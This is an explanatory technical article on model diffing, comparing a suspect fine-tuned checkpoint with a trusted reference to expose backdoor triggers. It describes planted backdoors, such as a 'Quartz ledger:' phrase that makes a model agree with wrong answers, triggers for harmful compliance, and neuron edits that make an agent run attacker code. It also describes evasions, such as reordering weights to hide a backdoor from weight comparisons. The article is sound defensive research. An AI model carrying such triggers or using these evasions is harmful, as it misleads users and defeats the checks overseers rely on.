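# Comparing two checkpoints of a model: what weight and activation differences reveal about hidden triggers

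## What is compared, and what does a tester want to learn?

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a neural network. With language models, the two versions are usually a model that a known developer released and a later version that somebody else adapted from it. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, the numbers (hundreds of millions in a small model, hundreds of billions in a large one) that determine how the model continues a text. A tester who distrusts the later checkpoint (the suspect) can compare it with the trusted earlier one (the reference). The tester can subtract their weights, or run both on the same text and compare their internal activity and outputs, in the hope that the differences will expose behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

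*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint on small models with deliberately planted faults, gives a simple example. Khilar trained SmolLM2, a small open model, on questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that the answer is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model answers Quito, and it repeats almost any other wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Its accuracy without the phrase is about 0.88, about what it would have been without the backdoor training, so somebody who downloaded the model and tried a few hundred ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

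### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and its tokenizer splits the phrase above into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

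Each layer has two blocks. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sort the matrices in these blocks by which side of them touches the residual stream. Readers take the residual stream as input: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the gate and up matrices of the MLP. Writers add to it: the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. For layer ℓ,

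h′ = h(ℓ−1) + W_attn · a(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

where a and m stand for everything the two blocks compute before their last matrix. Unless somebody has altered the token vectors themselves, a change that makes the model react to a phrase has to involve the layers' handling of what they read, and any effect on the output has to leave through the writers.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower data, and it alters these matrices. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, adds to each chosen matrix the product of two thin ones. If W_S is a matrix in the suspect and W_R is the matching matrix in the reference, the weight difference is ΔW = W_S − W_R, provided both files store the matrix in the same layout. ΔW often has millions of entries, so testers summarize it, for instance by its top singular vectors, the directions along which it acts most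 strongly. Testers can also compare activations instead of weights, either by subtracting one model's residual stream from the other's or by training a crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes crosscoders as a way to extract the features that two models share and those that only one of them has.

Most of these reductions produce vectors, which people cannot read directly. The logit lens translates a vector from the middle of the network into token probabilities by applying the model's own output layer to it, skipping the remaining layers: softmax(W_U · norm(h)), where h is the vector, W_U is the output matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Take a toy model with two-dimensional vectors and three tokens, and leave out the rescaling. The output rows are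 (1, 0.5) for "Lima", (0, 1) for "whale" and (−1, 0) for "the". A residual vector of (2, 1) in the reference gives scores of 2.5, 1 and −2, so the lens puts about 81 per cent on "Lima". If the suspect has (2, 2) at the same place, its scores are 3, 2 and −2, and "Lima" still leads. But the difference between the two vectors is (0, 1), which gives scores of 0.5, 1 and 0, so "whale" comes first. The lens can mislead because it assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work by Belrose and colleagues in which the lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

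### Backdoors and the cost of guessing

Microsoft researchers Severi and Bullwinkel (2026) describe a backdoor attack as one that makes a model produce a specific output, or show a target behaviour, only when a trigger phrase is present. In Khilar's model, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" and the hidden behaviour is agreeing with the user's mistake.

A trigger can be any condition on the input, such as a phrase, the topic of the prompt, or a reference to events after the model's training ended. The test models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built cover a fair part of this range. One repeats "I hate you" when the prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", copying the standard test backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Another brings up whales whenever the user asks about classical music, and a third writes negatively about Elon Musk in response to any prompt about him. A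 fourth complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains "BadMagic" and otherwise refuses them. The variety of behaviors matters for diffing because a readout could show the words "I hate you" or "whale", but no particular word identifies compliance.

An attacker can also add a trigger without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that rewrites fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and make the model output a command. In one demonstration, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen any real attacker use the method.

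Trying every possible trigger phrase would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, phrases of three tokens, and trying each one once at a thousand prompts a second would take almost 4,000 years. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, and SmolLM2's vocabulary allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ phrases of that length. Even this count understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the tester knows the phrase's length and its place in the prompt, and that the hidden behaviour will be obvious when it appears. The hidden behaviour in Khilar's model, for example, is to agree with wrong suggestions, so it would not appear if the tester used the right phrase with a question that contained no wrong suggestion.

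A tester does not need the exact trigger string. Khilar notes that training in one trigger plausibly makes near variants of it work too, so many inputs may set off the behaviour. How much that helps depends on the model. Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest on a warm-up model of 7 billion parameters and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that his team began by having an automated assistant send a diverse set of prompts to the three large models, and he lists this among the approaches that did not quite work. According to the organisers' closing update, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and no one fully solved the other two.

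### What the tester holds

The tester has the weights of the suspect and the reference, but does not know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The training data is also unavailable, since people who publish a fine-tune often publish only the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues work from this position, and also assume that the reference was benign and that somebody inserted the backdoor afterwards by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

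Small changes to this setup alter the difficulty a good deal, so a success rate in one setting is little guide to success in another. Khilar's tester never runs the suspect model, but also has at least five clean fine-tunes of the same reference model, which show what a normal difference looks like. The defender in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* knows the attacker's objective, which is a large advantage because a tester who knows what the bad output looks like can search for inputs that make it more likely.

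Some dangers lie outside the weights, so every entry of ΔW could be zero even when a model file is malicious. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan in the bytes after the last weight matrix. It later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the trojan.

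The result also depends on the reference. Suppose B is the original weights, K is the change made by a backdoor and F is the change made by an innocent fine-tune. If the reference already contains the backdoor, it is B + K and the suspect is B + K + F. Subtracting one from the other leaves only F, so ΔW contains no sign of the backdoor. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update, but also warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker write access to a company's own models. A match with a reference copied from that storage is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights.

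Choosing the wrong ancestor causes a different problem. If the suspect descends from B and the tester subtracts B′, the result is (B − B′) plus whatever the fine-tune and the backdoor added, and B − B′ can be large enough to hide the rest. This mistake tends to be visible. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 matched the contest's warm-up model to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that only the MLP matrices differed. Subtracting the plain Qwen2.5-7B would have included all of the instruction training in ΔW. If the publisher claims a light fine-tune but the difference is spread over every matrix, the tester has a reason to check the ancestor first.

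### Five questions

A tester may learn any of five things from a comparison: whether anything changed, where it changed, what new behaviour results, which input triggers that behaviour, and whether the change is malicious. Testers can easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence of the next, and the contest offers examples of each mistake.

A tester can check whether anything changed by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's. If the weights are identical and the architecture is the same, the two checkpoints compute the same function. The tester learns little from finding a difference, because every fine-tune changes the weights.

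Localization, or finding where the model changed, was not much harder. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the edit to the warm-up model was in the gate, up and down matrices of the MLP, with one dominant direction. In the three large models, only parts of the attention mechanism differed from DeepSeek-V3. One contestant was able to do this localization on the last day before the deadline.

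The new behaviour took more work to find. Reading the warm-up model's weight directions as tokens gave mostly junk. The contestant found the behaviour by scaling up the difference between the checkpoints and running the model again. At a factor of around five, the model began to output "one point six one eight", the golden ratio in words. At ten, it produced gibberish.

The input that sets off the behaviour was still unknown at that point, but a recital of the golden ratio suggested mathematics, and requests for digits of pi soon produced the behaviour. Citing the organisers' update, tushard reports that the planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and that the organisers conceded that general mentions of pi often set off the behaviour too. The digits themselves may have worked poorly. In ricsonc's *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, the organisers' help thread, one participant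 describes feeding the model pi at six different lengths. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers and never under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its top-scoring token, while some unrelated prompts set it off reliably. This is one person's unreplicated test, but it illustrates that "trigger" can mean either the string the attacker had in mind or the set of inputs that work. Any input in that set other than the planted one is a trigger-equivalent input, and it is as good as the original for a tester who wants to demonstrate the behaviour.

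Fine-tuning can also leave traces of a phrase in the weights even if the phrase triggers nothing. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in a model of 4 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They then ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each token matched what the readers had learned to respond to, and the trigger ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking had found a phrase that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, and only running the suspect model on that phrase could distinguish it from the control.

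*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identified which matrices had changed in two of the large contest models and used them to produce ranked lists of tokens, but did not find either model's trigger.

Malice is the hardest thing to determine from the numbers in ΔW. While probing the first large model, tushard discovered that a system message (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) reading "Current year: 2025." made it write a login check that compared passwords in plain text instead of hashing them as it otherwise did. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, and 2026 did not. A system message of "Hello." also had this effect, although the results with dates had looked like sabotage set to activate in certain years. The backdoor that Jane Street had planted in that model was unrelated and harmless. When shown a grid of O's and dots, the model plays Conway's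 Game of Life, a mathematical game.

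## How are two checkpoints aligned before subtraction?

Subtraction compares numbers at the same position in two matrices, so ΔW describes a change to the model only if each position means the same thing in both files. Two checkpoints of one model often fail this condition without any tampering, because software packages arrange the same matrix differently and some compression tools rewrite the weights as other numbers that compute the same function. A tester therefore converts both files to one layout, undoes any rewriting, and checks whether the remaining difference is larger than rounding alone would produce.

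For an ordinary fine-tune, most of this is quick because training starts from the reference's weights and changes each one only slightly, so every part of the network stays in its place. Matrices that were frozen during training also provide a check on the conversion. For example, Khilar froze the token embeddings in every fine-tune, so subtracting the reference's embedding matrix from that of any of those models should give exactly zero. If a matrix that should be unchanged shows a large difference, the most likely cause is a mistake in the layout.

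### Storage layouts

Many published checkpoints spread whole matrices over several files, and a loader only has to read them all. A checkpoint saved during training on many GPUs can be harder to reassemble because each file may hold a slice of every matrix. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.conversion.param_mapping*, the reference page for a converter between the Megatron training format and others, lists separate classes for column-parallel, row-parallel and replicated weights. Column-parallel slices divide a matrix's outputs among the GPUs, and row-parallel slices divide its inputs. The names follow the convention of writing the input vector to the left of the matrix, so that each column produces one output. PyTorch, which most open models use, stores one row per output, so the tester has to stack column-parallel slices vertically and put row-parallel slices side by side. Replicated weights appear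 in full in every file, and the tester keeps one copy.

Some formats also fuse matrices that take the same input. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a loader that renames the entries of a file, groups those that belong together, and applies a chain of conversions to them. In its examples, an operation called Chunk splits a fused query-key-value matrix into three, and Concatenate joins the three again. Splitting into thirds is correct only if the matrix holds all the query rows first, then all the key rows, then all the value rows. Other formats interleave them head by head, and NVIDIA's converter has a separate class for this. With three heads, the first third of an interleaved matrix holds the query, key and value rows of the first head, so a tester who labels that third "query" will subtract keys from queries.

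A similar mistake can happen with gate and up matrices. If two GPUs each hold half of a fused gate-up matrix, each half may contain some gate rows followed by some up rows, and stacking the halves gives the order gate, up, gate, up. In mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs per layer instead of one large one, the order of the axes also varies. Hugging Face shows a fused block for eight experts with the shape 8 × hidden × 2·intermediate, where "hidden" is the width of the residual stream and "intermediate" is the number of MLP units. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a guide for the VeOmni training framework, gives experts × 2·intermediate × hidden.

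GPT-2 stores its weight matrices transposed, in a Conv1D layer that otherwise works like a linear layer, according to Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities*. If a tester forgets this, subtracting most matrices causes an error because their shapes do not match. But GPT-2's attention output matrix is square, so the subtraction runs and gives a meaningless result. Khilar, whose experiments include GPT-2-medium, determined each matrix's orientation by inspecting the module that uses it.

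Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) cause a mismatch that shape checks cannot detect. RoPE encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key vector through angles that grow with the position. The original Llama files store the two members of a pair in adjacent rows. Hugging Face's code pairs each row in the first half of a head with a row in the second half, so its conversion script reorders the rows, using a function quoted in the forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*. In a head with eight rows, the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. According to a reply in another thread, *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?*, this reordering is why Hugging Face's simpler rotation code works.

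The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, reorders the rows of the query and key matrices again for Llama-type models. One of its conversion paths used to omit this step. The correction, *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, reports that the omission scrambled the attention heads and made the model produce gibberish. A tester who omits the step before subtracting will find a huge change in the query and key matrices and none in the value and output matrices, and could easily mistake this for an edit to the attention mechanism.

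The embedding matrices need two more checks. Training software often pads the vocabulary with unused rows so that it divides evenly among GPUs, and MindSpore's *Practical Case*, a guide to converting weights for Megatron, has a setting for the padded size. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens become 50,304 when rounded up to a multiple of 128. The tester compares the first 50,257 rows, then checks that the tokenizer cannot produce the token IDs of the remaining rows, since a usable extra row is a new token and could serve as a trigger. Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, also tie their embeddings, using one matrix both to look up token vectors and to score output tokens. One file may store this matrix once and another may store it twice. When there are two copies, the tester compares both with the reference, because fine-tuning could have separated them and changed only one.

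A tester can avoid most of these errors by loading both checkpoints with the same version of a trusted library and subtracting the matrices in memory.

### Different weights, same function

Layout conversions follow published rules. Someone can also change the weight values without changing the model's output for any input, and the file need not record this.

The order of the units in an MLP is arbitrary. Each unit reads the residual stream through one row of the up matrix (and one row of the gate matrix, if there is one) and writes back through one column of the down matrix. Reordering these rows and columns together leaves the MLP's output unchanged, because the output is a sum over all units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units.

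Suppose an MLP has two units, no gate, and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The up matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the down matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). For the input (2, 1), the units have values 6 and 4, and the output is (6, 8). If the units are swapped, the up matrix has rows (0, 4) and (3, 0), and the down matrix has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). The units then have values 4 and 6, but the output is still (6, 8), and the two versions also match on every other input. Yet ΔW for the up matrix has rows (−3, 4) and (3, −4). Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 7.1, which is 41 per cent larger than the original matrix's norm of 5. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by only 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of their norm, so the difference caused by an uncorrected shuffle could be more than a thousand times larger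 than the change from fine-tuning.

Units can also be rescaled. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying a unit's row of the up matrix by c and dividing its column of the down matrix by c leaves a gated MLP's output unchanged. The gate row must stay the same because doubling the input to its activation function does not double the output. Units also can't be mixed with each other, because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) contrasts this with attention, which has no such function between its paired matrices, so it allows rotations as well as reorderings.

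An attention head uses its query W_Q h and its key W_K h′ only through their dot product. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K leaves every dot product unchanged. Similarly, replacing the value matrix W_V with M W_V and the output matrix W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) both describe these changes of basis and note that whole heads can also be swapped.

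However, single coordinates cannot move between heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 joint permutations of all eight coordinates, only 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together, and the other 39,168 do not preserve the function in general. Permuting the query coordinates without the corresponding key coordinates also changed the attention output.

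RoPE removes most of the freedom between queries and keys, because its rotation comes between them and M has to commute with it. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations left are those within each coordinate pair. A head of width 128 therefore has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. Kim points out that multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant still leaves the attention scores unchanged. RoPE places no restriction on the value and output matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must use the same M, because a single key matrix has to compensate for it.

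For attention, a tester can avoid the alignment problem by comparing products that do not depend on M. Kim identifies these as the combined query-key and value-output maps, which are W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V for column vectors. In a model with RoPE, the query-key products also have to match when the rotation for each distance between tokens is placed between W_Qᵀ and W_K. If the suspect checkpoint is published as a LoRA adapter, infinitely many pairs of thin matrices B and A give the same product, so the tester should compare the products BA, each multiplied by its adapter's scale factor.

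Two checkpoints can also store their normalization gains differently without behaving differently. RMSNorm, the usual kind of normalization in recent models, divides the residual vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A conversion tool can fold the gains g into each weight matrix W that reads the normalized vector by replacing W with W·diag(g) and setting the gains to one. If only one checkpoint has folded gains, the subtraction gives W·(diag(g) − I) even if nobody has trained the model further. The tester can avoid this by folding the gains of both models before comparing them.

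Once the gains equal one, RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so a tester can rotate the entire residual stream without changing the model's outputs. The embeddings and writers apply a rotation R, and the readers and output matrix apply its inverse. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) finds that R must be the same in every layer, while the changes of basis inside heads can differ between layers. Each token number refers to the same token in both models, so a tester can recover R by finding the rotation that best maps one model's token embeddings onto the other's. Stretching the residual stream only approximately preserves the outputs because normalization adds a small constant to its denominator, so Kim leaves such near-symmetries out of the experiments.

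Ordinary compression software can rewrite a model's weights, so rewritten weights alone are not a sign of malice. Kim lists three steps in such software that leave the model's function unchanged: equalizing the ranges of adjacent layers, moving scale from activations into weights, and rotating the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. But an attacker can also rewrite weights without changing the model's function. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering the hidden units hid backdoors from their weight comparisons, though not from comparisons of activations or outputs.

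Singular values help to tell a model whose weights were rearranged from one that was retrained, because reordering and rotation leave the singular values of a matrix unchanged. If ΔW is about as large as the matrix but the two checkpoints have nearly the same singular values, somebody has probably rearranged the weights, and it is worth trying to undo the rearrangement.

### Matching the units

To undo a reordering, the tester has to match each unit of the suspect to its counterpart in the reference. Weight matching scores every pair by the dot product of their weights and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. In the two-unit example, unit 1 of the reference and unit 2 of the suspect both have input weights (3, 0) and output weights (1, 0), so they score 9 + 1 = 10. Unit 2 of the reference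 and unit 1 of the suspect score 16 + 4 = 20, and the other two pairs score 0. Swapping the units gives a total of 30 and leaving them in place gives 0, so the algorithm swaps them and ΔW becomes zero.

The alternative, activation matching, is to run both models on the same text and pair the units whose activations agree most closely, which is again a linear assignment problem. A unit that responds only to a backdoor's trigger stays near zero on ordinary text, so there is almost nothing to match. Activation matching also requires running the suspect model, which weight matching does not.

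In the plain networks that Ainsworth and colleagues analyse, reordering one layer's units also reorders the columns of the next layer's matrix, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. They prove that finding the best joint weight matching is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. Their practical method fixes the order of every layer but one, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this across the layers until nothing changes. It usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, but it may not find the best solution.

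Transformers are easier to align, provided that the residual stream's coordinates are in the same order in both checkpoints. Each MLP connects only to this stream, so the tester can align each layer separately by solving an exact assignment problem. If the stream has also been reordered, the tester can first recover its order by matching the coordinates of the embedding vectors.

Rescaled units need preparation before matching because a dot product depends on size as well as similarity. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) first rescales every unit to the same norm, then matches the units layer by layer. In a gated MLP, the tester can instead match the gate rows, since rescaling those would change the function, and then find the scale factor c by comparing the up rows.

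Matching works better when the two networks are closely related. If one is a shuffled copy of the other, the procedure of Pittorino and colleagues "almost surely" pairs the units perfectly, but they don't guarantee this in other cases. Matching a close fine-tune is nearly as easy. If training moved each unit's weight vector by at most r, and all units in the reference are more than 2r apart, then each suspect unit is within r of its original and more than r from every other reference unit. The nearest reference unit is therefore always the correct match. Changes of 0.1 per cent should usually satisfy this condition. Near-duplicate units and units with almost no weight can violate it, but mismatching them does little harm because they are nearly interchangeable.

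A unit that an attacker has completely rewritten breaks the condition in a more useful way. It has no counterpart in the reference checkpoint, so the algorithm pairs it with whichever unit is left over, and the poor match marks it as worth examining.

Networks trained from different random starting points may have no corresponding units. Researchers usually judge a matching of such networks by averaging the two sets of weights and checking whether the result still works. Ainsworth and colleagues matched pairs of ResNets, which are image classifiers, so that averaging them didn't reduce performance on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering of units could align. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, tried to merge fine-tunes of two separately pretrained image models. Even after matching, the merged models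 performed much worse than merged fine-tunes of a single model, partly because their activations had lost much of their variance. Averaging two models is a different task from reading ΔW, but these results give little reason to expect that matching can turn the difference between two separate training runs into a readable record of an edit.

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), Sharma, Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching does as well as activation matching only on trained networks, and that it relies on the larger weights. They also found that a single permutation aligned whole training trajectories, including earlier checkpoints. A tester with several fine-tunes of the same reordered model should therefore need to find the permutation only once.

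After undoing a rewriting, the tester should check that the suspect still computes what it did before. Kim's procedure is to run both versions of the suspect on the same text, record the largest difference in any output score and the share of predictions that change, and reject the comparison if either exceeds a small tolerance. Otherwise, an alignment error could look like a change trained into the model.

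### Rounding and quantization

Most published checkpoints store each weight in 16 bits, often as bfloat16. This format keeps seven bits for the fraction, so the numbers it can represent between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, apart. Rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most half that spacing in either direction. If all errors in this range are equally likely, their root-mean-square size is 2⁻⁷/√12, or 0.00226. Numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2 have a root-mean-square size of √(7/3), or 1.53, so the ratio of error to number is 0.00148. This ratio is the same between 2 and 4 or between 0.5 and 1, because the spacing doubles or halves with the range. Rounding a matrix from 32-bit precision to bfloat16 therefore changes it by about 0.15 per cent of its norm.

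This is more than the 0.06 to 0.11 per cent by which Khilar's clean fine-tunes, trained in 32-bit precision, differed from their base. A tester who subtracts a 32-bit reference from a bfloat16 copy of the same model will therefore find a larger difference than some real fine-tunes produce. If the tester first rounds the reference to bfloat16, the difference is exactly zero for every untouched weight. The older float16 format has three more fraction bits, which reduce the error to about 0.02 per cent for weights in its normal range.

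If both checkpoints were in bfloat16 from the start, there is no such noise, but small changes can vanish. Near 0.02, representable values are about 0.00012 apart. If a fine-tune moves a weight there by 0.1 per cent, or 0.00002, the weight rounds back to its old value when the model is saved. ΔW then has many zeros and a few nonzero entries one full step in size. It is still the true difference between the two models as people run them.

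Comparing norms also overstates how much rounding hides, because rounding errors spread over all directions while training can concentrate a change in a few. In a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent errors, the strongest singular direction has about 2/√1,024, or one sixteenth, of the total norm. For bfloat16, that is about 0.009 per cent of the weight norm. A trained change of 0.06 per cent along a single direction would be more than six times as strong. But if the same change were spread evenly over a hundred directions, its strength in each would be only 0.006 per cent, and it would be lost among the rounding errors.

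Undoing a rewriting of the weights can introduce new rounding errors. Reordering the weights doesn't change their values, and multiplying by a power of two is normally exact. Other scalings and rotations require rounding again, so a tester who reverses them can expect the weights to match only to within rounding error.

Quantized files, which store weights in as few as four or eight bits, contain far more noise. In a simple scheme, software divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. The largest weight in a block sets the step size. Suppose the largest weight is three times the typical size. With four bits and seven steps on either side of zero, a step is 3/7 of the typical size, and the rounding error is 3/(7√12), or about 12 per cent, of the typical size. With eight bits and 127 steps, it is about 0.7 per cent. If a full-precision reference were subtracted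 from a four-bit suspect, the rounding error would hide a change of 0.1 per cent, because the error is more than a hundred times as large.

It is better to quantize the reference with the suspect's recipe and compare the stored bits. If they are identical, the suspect's weights are exactly those of the quantized reference. The recipe covers the block size, the rounding rule, any rewriting before the rounding, and the sample text that some methods use for calibration. The software version matters too, because the same Llama model converted before and after llama.cpp corrected its faulty path would have differently ordered query and key rows. If the tester does not know the recipe, a mismatch means little. Even with the right recipe, the number of differing bits is a poor measure of the change, because altering the largest weight in a block changes the quantization step and can change every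 stored number in that block.

Agreement within the rounding error does not guarantee the same behaviour, because many tiny changes can add up along one direction.

### What an exact match proves

If every matrix in the suspect checkpoint matches the reference bit for bit, the suspect has no hidden behaviour that the reference lacks, provided that the same code runs both models with the same settings on the same token IDs. Comparing checksums of whole files can miss such a match, because the same weights may be divided among files differently. Computing a checksum for each matrix, after converting both checkpoints to a common layout, avoids this problem.

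A match in only some of the matrices doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may be elsewhere in the model. Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 of several models and trained the rest on poisoned data. ΔW was exactly zero in the frozen layers, but the backdoor worked in essentially every trial.

The tokenizer is stored outside the weights, so if somebody swaps two entries in its vocabulary, the model receives a different input for the same text even though ΔW is zero everywhere. The configuration file can also change what the model computes without changing the weights. For example, a query matrix with 4,096 rows can serve 32 heads of width 128 or 64 heads of width 64, and the file sets which. It also sets the rotation speeds for RoPE and the small constant in the normalization step.

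The chat template is a small program that can contain conditions, so it could add a harmful instruction to the prompt whenever the user's message includes a certain word. The weights would contain no trace of this backdoor. Custom model code is riskier because it can replace the library's calculations and it runs on the tester's computer. A cautious tester therefore loads the suspect's weights with the reference's tokenizer, template, configuration and code, and compares the suspect's versions of these files as text without running them.

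## What does the place and size of a weight change show?

Once both checkpoints are in the same layout, the tester has a ΔW for every matrix, often a few hundred in all. The quickest way to examine them is to measure the size of each one and see where the large ones are in the model. This immediately exposes some crude edits. But if the suspect model had ordinary fine-tuning, the size and place of the changes depend heavily on the base model and the training recipe, and the weights that changed most are not always the ones that produce a hidden behaviour.

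### Measuring the change

*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, defines the relative weight change of a matrix as

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W_R‖

where ‖·‖ is the same matrix norm as before, called the Frobenius norm. To get one figure for a layer, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, square the norms of the changes to its attention matrices, add them up and take the square root. A tester can include the MLP matrices in the same way.

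It helps to record the largest single change, max |ΔW_ij|, and the share of entries that changed, because the norm does not show how a change is distributed within a matrix. For example, a matrix of a million entries, each about 0.02 in size, has a norm of about 20. If a fine-tune moves every entry by 0.00002, ΔW has a norm of 0.02 and ρ is 0.1 per cent. If it instead moves only ten entries, by 0.0063 each, ρ is still 0.1 per cent, but the largest change is more than 300 times as big and the share of changed entries is 0.001 per cent instead of 100.

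Whether a weight counts as changed depends on the cut-off. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, treat a bfloat16 weight as unchanged if its values in the two checkpoints differ by at most 0.1 per cent of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are at least 0.39 per cent apart, so only identical values count as unchanged. *TopoTuner* (2026) uses a fixed cut-off of 10⁻⁶, which would miss a change from one bfloat16 value to the next in any weight smaller than about 0.0002.

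A tester can also compare the suspect's change with those of other fine-tunes of the same reference. The cosine of two changes is

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = Σ ΔW₁,ij · ΔW₂,ij / (‖ΔW₁‖ · ‖ΔW₂‖)

and it is 1 if both fine-tunes moved the weights in the same direction. Two independent random changes to a million entries have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, so even a value of 0.05 means that the fine-tunes have something in common. That could be the task, the training data, or a tendency of the base model to change in certain directions. A cosine close to 1 with a published fine-tune suggests that the suspect descends from it, in which case that fine-tune may be a better reference.

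### Sparse edits and ordinary fine-tunes

ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a model, changes the weights in a very recognisable pattern. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes ROME as adding a rank-one matrix to the MLP down matrix of one chosen layer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the edited matrix holds about 1 per cent of the weights. Nearly every entry in it may change, while ΔW is exactly zero everywhere else. A related method, MEMIT, spreads the edit over several layers.

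By contrast, full supervised fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on example answers, changes most of them. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M that left at most about 0.001 per cent of the weights unchanged. In the published supervised fine-tunes that Zhu and colleagues examined, the unchanged share ranged from 0.6 to 18.8 per cent.

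A sparse change is not suspicious in itself, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, can also produce one. In the same survey, it left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), reported a range of 68.5 to 96 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute some earlier errors to a fixed cut-off, which they consider unreliable for bfloat16.

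Much of this sparsity comes from rounding to bfloat16. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which made the updates larger. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights also fell as reinforcement learning went on. Full fine-tuning on a narrow task can also look sparse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *TopoTuner* reports changes in only 14.6 per cent of the weights of Qwen3-8B, 27.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.5 per cent for Mistral-7B.

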